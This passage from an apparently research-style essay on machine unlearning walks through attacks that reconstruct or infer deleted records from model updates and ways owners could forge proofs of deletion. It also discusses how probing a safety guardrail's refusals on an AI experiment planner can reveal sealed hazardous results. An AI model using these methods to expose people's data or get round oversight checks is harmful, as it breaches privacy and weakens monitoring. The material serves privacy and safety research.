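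Alternatively, the laboratory can choose its experiments at random before it sees any results. The policy then doesn't depend on y₁, and all three targets coincide, provided the laboratory would have kept to the same schedule. Rubin recommended randomised designs for a related reason: they make a Bayesian analysis less sensitive to the prior. But random choice wastes more experiments on harmless compounds. If 100 of 1,000 compounds are hazardous, following up the 270 that screen positive tests 90 of the hazardous ones, while following up 270 at random tests about 27.

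A partly random policy limits the evidence in the log. Since p(a₂ | θ) is a weighted average of the policy's probabilities for a₂, the log entry can't change the odds by a factor greater than the ratio of the largest of those probabilities to the smallest. For the 0.8/0.3 policy, that limit is 0.8 / 0.3 = 2.67 with a follow-up and 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 without one. Strict limits remove most of the benefit of screening, though. Following up 33% of positives and 30% of negatives keeps the ratio to 1.1, but 33% of hazardous compounds then get a follow-up, compared with 31% of harmless ones.

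The loss is much smaller if the aim is to reduce uncertainty everywhere rather than to find hazards or the best arm. In linear regression with known noise, the uncertainty depends only on the inputs, so a laboratory can plan the most informative experiments before seeing any results.

Hiding the design log takes less work but is less reliable. Readers can still infer from the retained posterior which experiments the laboratory ran. In a normal model where the prior and each reading have a precision of 1, a posterior with a precision of 2 includes one reading. If the laboratory follows up only positive screens, readers can then infer that the screen was positive. Hiding the log also prevents others from checking the work. If the laboratory destroys the log, nobody can later delete y₂, because its likelihood depends on which experiment produced it.

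Rerunning the experiments without y₁ is the only way to obtain a history of the third kind. A rerun gives only one of the many histories that might have happened, because new measurements have new noise. It may take minutes for a simulated process, but in a laboratory it could take as long as the original work, and the samples may no longer exist. The people or programs choosing the new experiments must also have no information about the deleted result, because otherwise they may choose the same follow-ups again.

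## Can an observer recover or verify what was deleted?

Anyone who has a model from before an exact deletion and another from after it can work out what the owner removed. Deletion divides the full posterior by the likelihood of the deleted data, so dividing the old posterior by the new one gives that likelihood back:

p(θ | all) / p(θ | retained) ∝ p(deleted | θ)

Suppose a coin's posterior changes from Beta(8, 4) to Beta(7, 4). The old density divided by the new one is proportional to θ, the likelihood of one head. In the example with two possible coins, deleting the tail raised the odds on the biased coin from 1.024 to 2.56. The old odds are 0.4 times the new ones, which is the factor a tail contributes.

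Someone who sees only the new posterior learns no more about the deleted observation than they could infer from the retained data, apart from traces such as the experiment logs discussed in the last section. The risk is that an observer could recover information about the deleted observation by comparing the old and new posteriors.

### Recovering a record from a regression

Suppose a linear regression has an intercept and one input variable, and the noise variance and both prior precisions are 1. The two retained observations have inputs 0 and 1, and both outcomes are 0. The deleted observation has input 3 and outcome 7. If we represent the intercept with an extra input that always equals 1, the deleted observation's input vector is x = (1, 3).

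| | Precision matrix | Linear term | Mean weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | [[4, 4], [4, 11]] | (7, 21) | (−0.25, 2) |
| After deletion | [[3, 1], [1, 2]] | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Difference | [[1, 3], [3, 9]] | (7, 21) | (−0.25, 2) |

The precision matrices before and after deletion differ by xxᵀ/σ². The top-left entry of this difference is 1/σ², because the intercept is 1, so an attacker who doesn't know the noise variance can still recover x by dividing the first row by that entry. The linear term changes by xy/σ², and dividing the first entry of that change by 1/σ² gives the outcome, 7.

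In a model without an intercept, deleting the observation would lower the precision by 9 and the linear term by 21. An attacker who knows the noise variance could then tell that the observation had either input 3 and outcome 7 or input −3 and outcome −7, but not which.

Owners often publish only the weights. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, show that these can be enough. Let β⁺ and β⁻ be the weights before and after deletion, and let C be the old precision matrix with σ² = 1. The update formula for regression then gives

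C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − xᵀβ⁻) × x

The bracket is a single number, the retrained model's error on the deleted observation. The left-hand side is therefore a multiple of x, and dividing it by its intercept entry gives x. In the example, the left-hand side is (7, 21), and dividing by 7 gives (1, 3). The attack fails only if the retrained model predicts the deleted outcome perfectly, because the weights then don't change.

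The attacker usually doesn't know C, but can estimate it from public records drawn from the same population. Bertran and colleagues used such an estimate to reconstruct deleted records almost perfectly from regressions that predicted income from 2018 American Community Survey data for three US states. The deletion requests exposed records that had been fairly safe, since a leading attack on the same kind of model without a deletion could barely detect whether a record had been in the training data.

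For other losses, the attack approximately reverses the Newton step of Guo and colleagues. That step moves the weights by H⁻¹g, so multiplying the change by the curvature H recovers the deleted observation's gradient g. In a linear classifier, g is a multiple of the input. It also reveals the label, because only the correct class has a negative intercept gradient.

Bertran and colleagues used this to reconstruct deleted images from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report how similar the reconstructions were to the deleted images rather than a single success rate. The reconstructions were more similar than both the average public image and the public image whose prediction changed most. On one kind of income classifier, the attack did only about as well as choosing the public record whose prediction changed most. They produced all the post-deletion models by full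 retraining, so the attack doesn't depend on any flaw in the deletion.

### Comparing predictions

Some attackers can only send queries to a model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, study an attacker who already has a record and wants to know whether the owner deleted it. The attack has three steps:

1. Train imitation models on similar data, then retrain them without particular records.
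2. Train a classifier to distinguish deleted records from records that were never used, based on the confidence of the imitation models before and after deletion.
3. Query both versions of the real model about the target record and give the answers to the classifier.

The table shows the probability that an attack ranks a randomly chosen deleted record above one that was never used, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

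| Model and dataset | Attack on the original model only | Attack on both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Insta-NY | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Decision tree, Adult (incomes) | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.496 | 0.511 |

The attack did only slightly better than guessing on the MNIST network, so the risk varies a lot between models. It was also weaker against SISA, which averages the predictions of several models and so reduces the effect of any one record.

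*Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) calls this kind of attack deletion inference, and proves that an attacker who can reconstruct a deleted record can also carry out deletion inference. Deletion inference is the weaker attack, but it can still do harm. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, an attacker who learns that someone's record was deleted also learns that the person had the disease.

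Deletion can also expose people whose data remain in the model. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) considers a person who requests a deletion and queries the model before and after it. Comparing the two versions gives that person a significant advantage in inferring whose data remain. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also found a higher risk for retained records. It tested an attack that classifies records as deleted, retained or never used, on five unlearning algorithms and six datasets. Earlier tests by Chen and colleagues found only a small effect on retained records, with scores below 0.6.

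If the owner releases whole posteriors and the observations are independent given θ, the requester gains nothing by comparing the old and new posteriors. They know their own record, so they could calculate the old posterior by multiplying the record's likelihood into the new one. But if the owner releases only weights or predictions, the size of the change depends on the retained data. In the regression formula above, a requester who knows x and y learns something about C, which summarises everyone's inputs.

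### Defences and their costs

Certified removal doesn't prevent these attacks. Its (ε, δ) guarantee compares the model after deletion with a retrained one, so an exact deletion has ε = 0 but can still reveal the whole record to someone who kept the original model.

The owner can withdraw old versions without making the deletion less exact. But nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded, and users may have saved the old model's answers.

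Deleting several records at once makes each one harder to identify. If we delete the readings 3 and 10 together from the normal-mean example, the count falls by 2 and the sum by 13, just as they would if we deleted 6 and 7. Someone who knows that the 3 was deleted can still work out the 10. In tests with logistic regression, Chen and colleagues found that deleting 10 of 5,000 records together lowered the attack's score from 0.972 to 0.842. Deleting in batches still gives an exact result, but until each batch is processed, the model keeps using data that people have asked to have deleted.

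Adding noise makes the deletion approximate. Suppose the owner adds fresh normal noise with standard deviation 5 to the number of heads in each published posterior. The noise has to be fresh because an observer could cancel repeated noise by subtraction. An observer who thinks it equally likely that the owner deleted one head or none would guess correctly only about 53% of the time. After ten tosses, this much noise would make the posterior useless. After 12,000 tosses, two thirds of them heads, it would typically move the posterior mean by about 3% of the posterior's standard deviation.

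Both versions of a neural network can be trained with differential privacy. This training reduced the attack's score on logistic regression from about 0.97 to about 0.5, but it usually lowers accuracy. Publishing only the predicted label reduced the score to about 0.55 and leaves the underlying model exact, though Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to recover the confidence values with many queries. Publishing only the highest confidence value hardly helped. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists similar defences, including postponing deletions. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* found that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy.

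### Keeping data in order to delete them

To divide out an observation, the owner must keep the record, store its factor, or ask the person to send the record again. Storing the factor doesn't protect the person much, because in a regression with an intercept anyone who sees xxᵀ and xy can read the record from them. Asking for the record again avoids storing it, but the owner has to check that it is the right one. The owner could do this by keeping a hash of each record, although someone with the hash could recover a simple record by testing every possible value.

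Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* that the risk of a data breach grows the longer an organisation keeps the data. Processing deletion requests in batches makes comparisons harder, but it increases this risk because organisations may keep the data for months.

The RELOAD method lets the owner erase the records as soon as someone asks. At the end of training, the owner stores the gradient of the loss on all the data. When a request arrives, the method subtracts the gradient on the retained data from the stored gradient, which leaves the gradient on the deleted data. It then takes one step that increases the loss on the deleted data, resets the weights that seem most closely tied to those data, and trains the network further on retained data.

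The result is approximate, but in tests it came closer to retraining than several methods that had access to the deleted data. Removing information about particular people from the language model Llama-2-7B took under eight minutes and used less than 0.025% of the retained data.

The subtraction that removes an observation can also reveal it. If an owner stores the total of 15 for the readings 2, 3 and 10, then erases the 10 and keeps the other two, anyone with access to the system can calculate 15 − 5 = 10. Newatia and colleagues respond that current attacks recover images poorly from gradients and often need information that an attacker wouldn't have here. This defence is reasonable when many images are deleted from a deep network together, but much weaker for a single record in a linear model, where the gradient is a multiple of the input.

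The owner may not need to store the total gradient. If training reached an exact minimum, the total is zero, so anyone with the old weights and the retained data can calculate the deleted data's gradient. Erasing a record from the files may therefore not be enough while a copy of the old model exists.

### Judging the whole system

The standard that Lu and colleagues applied to active learning is a general definition of deletion, which they call system-aware unlearning. It covers everything the system stores after a deletion. Let S be the original data, U the deleted data and I(S, U) the state of the system afterwards, including the model, any stored examples and any totals. The deletion is exact if there is a subset S′ of S such that, for every possible U,

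I(S, U) has the same distribution as I(S′ without U, nothing deleted)

The system must be in the state it would have reached by learning from S′ without the deleted data U. The same S′ has to work for every U, so that the choice of S′ can't reveal what someone later deletes. Lu and colleagues prove that S′ without U contains no more information about the deleted data than the full retained data do. An approximate version allows tolerances ε and δ, as in certified removal.

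A support vector machine shows how this differs from the usual standard. It separates two classes with the widest possible gap, and only the examples at the edge of the gap, the support vectors, affect the result. If the system stores only these, deleting any other example requires no work. If someone deletes a support vector, the system can refit using the remaining ones, but retraining on all the undeleted data might have used an example that the system had already discarded.

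The active-learning program from the last section meets this standard exactly. Lu and colleagues describe it as the first exact method for linear classification whose memory grows more slowly than the dataset. This is possible only because S′ can be smaller than S.

In other ways the standard is stricter than the usual one, which covers only the model. Changing Beta(8, 4) to Beta(7, 4) meets the stricter standard if the owner also erases the toss from the files, but not if a backup of Beta(8, 4) remains. Nguyen and colleagues suggest keeping the original variational posterior and repeating all deletions from there, which would fail because both that posterior and the deleted data stay in the system. RELOAD would also fail if the owner kept the old total gradient. The standard doesn't cover copies of the old model that other people have made.

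### Proving that a deletion took place

A person who asks for deletion may want proof, but the final parameters can't provide it. A uniform prior with any six heads and three tails gives a posterior of Beta(7, 4), so the model's owner might have deleted someone else's heads result instead. The posterior would be the same, but the record of the person who asked would still be on file.

For neural networks, one proposed proof of deletion is a training log that lists the saved weights at each step and the batch of examples used to compute the next weights. A verifier repeats the steps and checks that the results are close to the saved weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows how an owner could forge such a log. Wherever a batch contains the deleted record, the owner looks for another batch without it that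 gives nearly the same gradient, and lists that one instead, leaving the weights unchanged.

Finding a substitute batch is easier when batches are large, because the average gradients of large random batches are similar. On MNIST, Thudi and colleagues tried random batches of 1,000 images and chose the best. The resulting weights differed from the saved ones by about 10⁻⁶. The difference was less than 10⁻⁴ when all the substitutes came from a pool of 1,000 images.

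The same weights can therefore have two plausible training logs, one that includes the record and one that doesn't. Thudi and colleagues conclude that deletion must be defined by the algorithm rather than the parameters, and that a claim of deletion needs an outside audit. Their argument seems to support the need for an audit better than it supports the claim about definition. Exact removal requires the whole distribution of models to match the one retraining would produce. A single model that could have arisen either way doesn't show that the distributions match, and a verifier who has only that model can't check whether they do.

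In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a careful verifier would notice the forgery. Honest recomputation also produces small errors, because graphics cards may add numbers in a different order each time. When an attack replaced a whole batch, its errors were at least 10,000 times as large as those from honest recomputation at standard precision, and about 100 times as large in a less precise number format.

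The results were less reassuring when only one example was removed from a batch, as is usual for an erasure request. The forgery's error then ranged from about the size of the honest errors to nearly 100,000 times as large, depending on the example, the stage of training and the number format. A record normally appears once in every pass through the data, so the owner would have to successfully forge every step that used it. The verifier also has to choose an error threshold that isn't so strict that it rejects honest owners, whose errors were around 10⁻⁸ on the same type of graphics card but up to 10⁻⁶ on a different one.

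*The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that a randomly drawn example is extremely unlikely to work as a forgery. However, a dishonest owner can design one that does.

Cryptography can help with part of the problem. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let an owner prove they did a computation correctly without showing the data, and adds protection against two known forging methods. Thudi and colleagues point out that proving the computation isn't enough by itself, because an owner could correctly do the computation on forged data. The verifier also needs evidence of where the data came from.

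A conjugate model is much easier to check if the verifier can inspect the retained data. The verifier adds up the retained observations, combines the totals with the prior and compares the result with the owner's posterior. For counts, the two should match exactly. A match shows that the posterior reflects only the prior and the retained data. This check doesn't require a training log or the deleted record.

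A deletion is easier to fake in a conjugate model, because any data with the right totals will pass the verifier's check. Suppose an owner claims to have deleted the 10 from the readings 2, 3 and 10 but keeps the old posterior. They could show the verifier a file with the readings 4, 5 and 6, which have the same count and sum as the original three. To prevent this, the verifier needs records that the owner couldn't have changed, such as receipts given to contributors when they supplied their data. Even then, the check covers only the posterior that the owner presents. The verifier would have to inspect the owner's files and backups to find out whether they also kept the deleted record or an old posterior.

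## What does a system that plans experiments do after forgetting a hazardous result?

Some AI systems use a probabilistic model of the world to propose experiments. Deleting a hazardous result from such a model also changes which experiments the system proposes, and the system may propose the experiment that produced the deleted result.

### The Scientist AI proposal

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a system of this kind, which they call Scientist AI. They propose it as a safer alternative to AI agents, because it would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Its model of the world is a posterior over theories, with a prior that halves for every extra bit needed to state a theory. Research with the system would follow a cycle:

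1. The system learns a posterior over theories from the data so far.
2. It samples an experiment, favouring those likely to be most informative about which theory is right.
3. A guardrail, which can be another copy of the system, estimates the probability of harm and blocks the experiment if this is above a threshold.
4. People run or simulate the experiment and add the result to the data.

The cycle has no step for removing a result. One passage mentions deleting the system's own answers. A user can ask for a prediction on the assumption that someone will delete it immediately, so that the prediction can't influence the event. The system also keeps no memory between queries, but results stay in the training data and still affect the weights.

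Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) state the proposal mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. LawZero, the nonprofit that released the paper, calls it a formal safety case in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Here too the data only grow, and new observations are added to a larger dataset for a later training run. The paper requires that nobody curates the observations adversarially and that the dataset is used only as evidence. Removing a true result because of what people might do with it arguably breaks the second condition.

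Deletion can also weaken the assurance that the paper's safety theorem provides. The theorem relies on the posterior's own estimates of harm, and Bengio and colleagues say it doesn't establish whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. A guardrail could match the retained-data posterior perfectly and still approve a dangerous experiment because the owner had deleted the evidence of danger.

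Both papers contain arguments but no tests of a working system. According to the 2025 paper, researchers have tried its methods for learning a posterior over theories only on short theories in particular fields. The 2026 paper gives requirements for turning raw text into evidence, but no finished algorithm.

### Why the planner would run the experiment again

The usual measure of how informative an experiment will be comes from Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. It is the *expected information gain*, the average amount by which the result will reduce uncertainty about θ:

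EIG = H(θ) − E_y[ H(θ | y) ]

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no question where "yes" has probability p, H is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain.

Lindley designed the measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach decisions. It has no term for harm, so a discovery that would help someone build a weapon counts as much as a harmless one that reduces uncertainty by the same amount. *Optimal experimental design* reports that José Bernardo gave the measure a decision-theoretic justification in 1979, but the quantity to maximise stayed the same.

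*Optimal experimental design* (2024) and *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) show that the gain equals the mutual information between θ and the result, so we can also calculate it as the uncertainty about the result minus the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew θ.

Take the screen from the earlier example, which is positive with probability 0.9 for a hazardous compound and 0.2 for a harmless one, but suppose that the two are equally likely beforehand. A positive result then has probability 0.55, and the gain is

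H(0.55) − ½ [H(0.9) + H(0.2)] = 0.9928 − 0.5955 = 0.397 bits

| | Probability of a hazard | Value of running the screen next |
|---|---|---|
| Before any result | 0.5 | 0.397 bits |
| After a remembered positive | 0.818 | 0.258 bits |
| After deleting the positive | 0.5 | 0.397 bits |

If another experiment is worth 0.3 bits, a planner will choose it over the screen while the positive result is in the model, but will choose the screen once that result is deleted. Scientist AI would sample experiments instead of always choosing the best one. If it sampled in proportion to value and had four alternatives worth 0.3 bits each, the deletion would raise the screen's chance of selection from 18% to 25%. Screening a hazardous compound again has a 90% chance of reproducing the deleted finding.

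This assumes that the noise in the repeat is independent of the noise in the first measurement. If the screen always gave the same answer for the same compound, the expected information from a repeat would be zero for a planner that had kept the result, but still 0.397 bits for one that had forgotten it.

However, deleting a result can also make the planner less likely to repeat the experiment. If only 10% of compounds are hazardous, the screen's expected information gain is 0.145 bits at first and 0.350 bits after a positive, because the surprising result makes the planner less certain. Averaged over the possible results, remembering a result cannot increase the expected information gain from an independent repeat, but a hazardous discovery may well be one of the surprising results that do.

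*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) describes a system that scores experiments by what they would reveal about the right family of models and its parameters, given the data the system holds. Deleting an observation from that data can change the score of every possible experiment.

### Four ways to handle the result

Suppose the prior is even, the screen was positive, and a guardrail blocks work on any compound with a probability above 0.7 of being hazardous. The owner could treat the result in any of these ways:

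| Treatment | Planner's probability of a hazard | Would the screen run again? | What can leak | Safety use lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 0.5 | Quite possibly | Little, apart from old copies and logs | Warnings based on the result |
| Delete it and ban the experiment | 0.5, if the planner can't use the ban as evidence | No | That someone probably found something | Warnings about other work on the compound |
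| Seal it for safety screening | 0.5 | No, the guardrail blocks it | The result, through refusals | Planning that takes the hazard into account |
| Keep it and restrict outputs | 0.818 | No, the guardrail blocks it | The result, through theft or a failed filter | Little for the owner, but outsiders get fewer warnings |

These comparisons are arguments and arithmetic, not experimental findings.

**Deletion alone** removes the warning along with the result. The guardrail would have blocked the compound at 0.818 but lets it through at 0.5. Lowering the threshold below 0.5 would catch it, but would also block every compound that nobody has screened. (If other retained data point to the hazard, some of the warning survives.)

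**A ban** on the screen stops the planner from repeating it, but like a follow-up in the log, it can reveal the result the owner deleted. If the laboratory bans the screen only after positive results, a reader who knows this and sees the ban will return to a probability of 0.818. The planner could make the same inference if the ban were in its data. The 2026 version of Scientist AI treats what people write as evidence to explain, and a hazardous finding would be a good explanation for a ban. The owner would therefore have to enforce the ban in separate software.

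Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gives a more general version of this worry. An adversary who discovers that someone is trying to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable, and merely knowing that something is possible can help people reproduce it. But *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) holds that researchers can disclose that a restriction exists, and the basic reason for it, without defeating its purpose. It proposes that a committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert decide what to withhold.

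Which of them is right depends on what information is dangerous. Bostrom distinguishes hazards that come from detailed data from those that come from a general idea. If the danger is in a long procedure, someone who hears about a ban still has to work out most of the steps. In the screening example, the only secret is whether the result was positive, so announcing a ban reveals it.

A broader ban reveals less about the forgotten result. Suppose the laboratory has screened one of 20 compounds, found it positive, and bans the screen for all 20. A reader who knows this, but not which compound it was, gives each a probability of 0.516. The ban also rules out 19 screens that would each have provided an expected 0.397 bits. Even then, the planner may choose a different test that helps answer the same question. The follow-up test from the earlier example, which is positive with probability 0.8 or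 0.4, still provides an expected 0.125 bits.

**Sealing** the result means training the planner without it and the guardrail with it. The planner will propose the screen and the guardrail will refuse it. But anyone who can submit proposals can test the guardrail, and if it refuses only compounds that screened positive, one refusal reveals the result. Refusing half of the other proposals at random would lower the probability that a refused compound is hazardous from 0.818 to 0.613, but would also block a lot of useful work. Limiting who can submit proposals, and how many, seems more practical. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes structured access like this, where an unauthorised or dangerous request would lead to immediate loss of access and could be traced to the people responsible.

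A planner that keeps the result can avoid the hazard and design safer experiments around it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review, favours controls on dangerous capabilities, users and actions over restricting whole fields. Its recommendations include user verification, logs, human authorisation for high-risk experiments and limits on releasing exceptionally dangerous procedures. The planner still has the knowledge, though, and its expected information gain may be highest for experiments that work out the hazard in more detail. With the 10% prior, keeping a positive result more than doubled the value of testing again.

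### The case for deletion

The strongest argument for deletion is that nobody can steal or extract what a system no longer contains. Restrictions on outputs have to work every time, because one leak may be permanent. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that AI scientists make this problem worse, because they could generate knowledge so quickly that dangerous information spreads irreversibly. Bostrom similarly argues that discoveries from a country's military research can leak and strengthen its enemies.

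Experiments support part of this case. When O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of their training data, they removed about 8–9% of the documents and saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They tested for the missing knowledge with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones. The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, resisted retraining on the topic more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. This resistance matters most when the owner publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove a guardrail or a list of banned experiments.

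The tests are relevant to deletion because deletion is meant to give the same result as training without the documents. But they involved models that answer questions, not systems that choose experiments. No defence in the study withstood attacks that combined further training with prompts containing the dangerous information. A planner can recover the missing information by running the experiment again, so lacking it is probably a weaker safeguard for a planner than for a model that only answers questions.

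### The case for retention

A system that has forgotten a hazardous result can't warn anyone about it, whether the danger is misuse or an accident. A laboratory may then repeat a dangerous experiment without the precautions it would have taken if it had known the earlier result. Requiring human approval for high-risk experiments helps only if someone recognises the risk, and the deletion may have removed the reason to flag it.

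In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that much hazardous knowledge also has beneficial uses, which unlearning can damage. Like Shumailov and colleagues, they warn that a model may rebuild what it has forgotten, and they add that unlearning can interfere with other safety measures. Their paper reviews existing work and reports no new experiments. Dividing out the likelihood exactly avoids some of the side effects, but it removes a result's protective uses along with its harmful ones.

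Researchers already struggle to assess how much AI could assist weapons development. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studying this can break laws or treaties, and relevant data are often classified. Researchers therefore often test harmless substitute tasks, which leaves considerable uncertainty about the size of the risk. Deleting hazardous results would leave them with even less evidence.

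The better choice seems to depend on whether the owner can keep control of the system. If the weights will be public, the case for deletion is stronger, because sealing and output restrictions won't hold after the release. If the system will stay in a secure laboratory and keep proposing experiments, sealing seems better than deletion alone, because it hides the result from the planner but still lets the guardrail stop the planner from finding it again.
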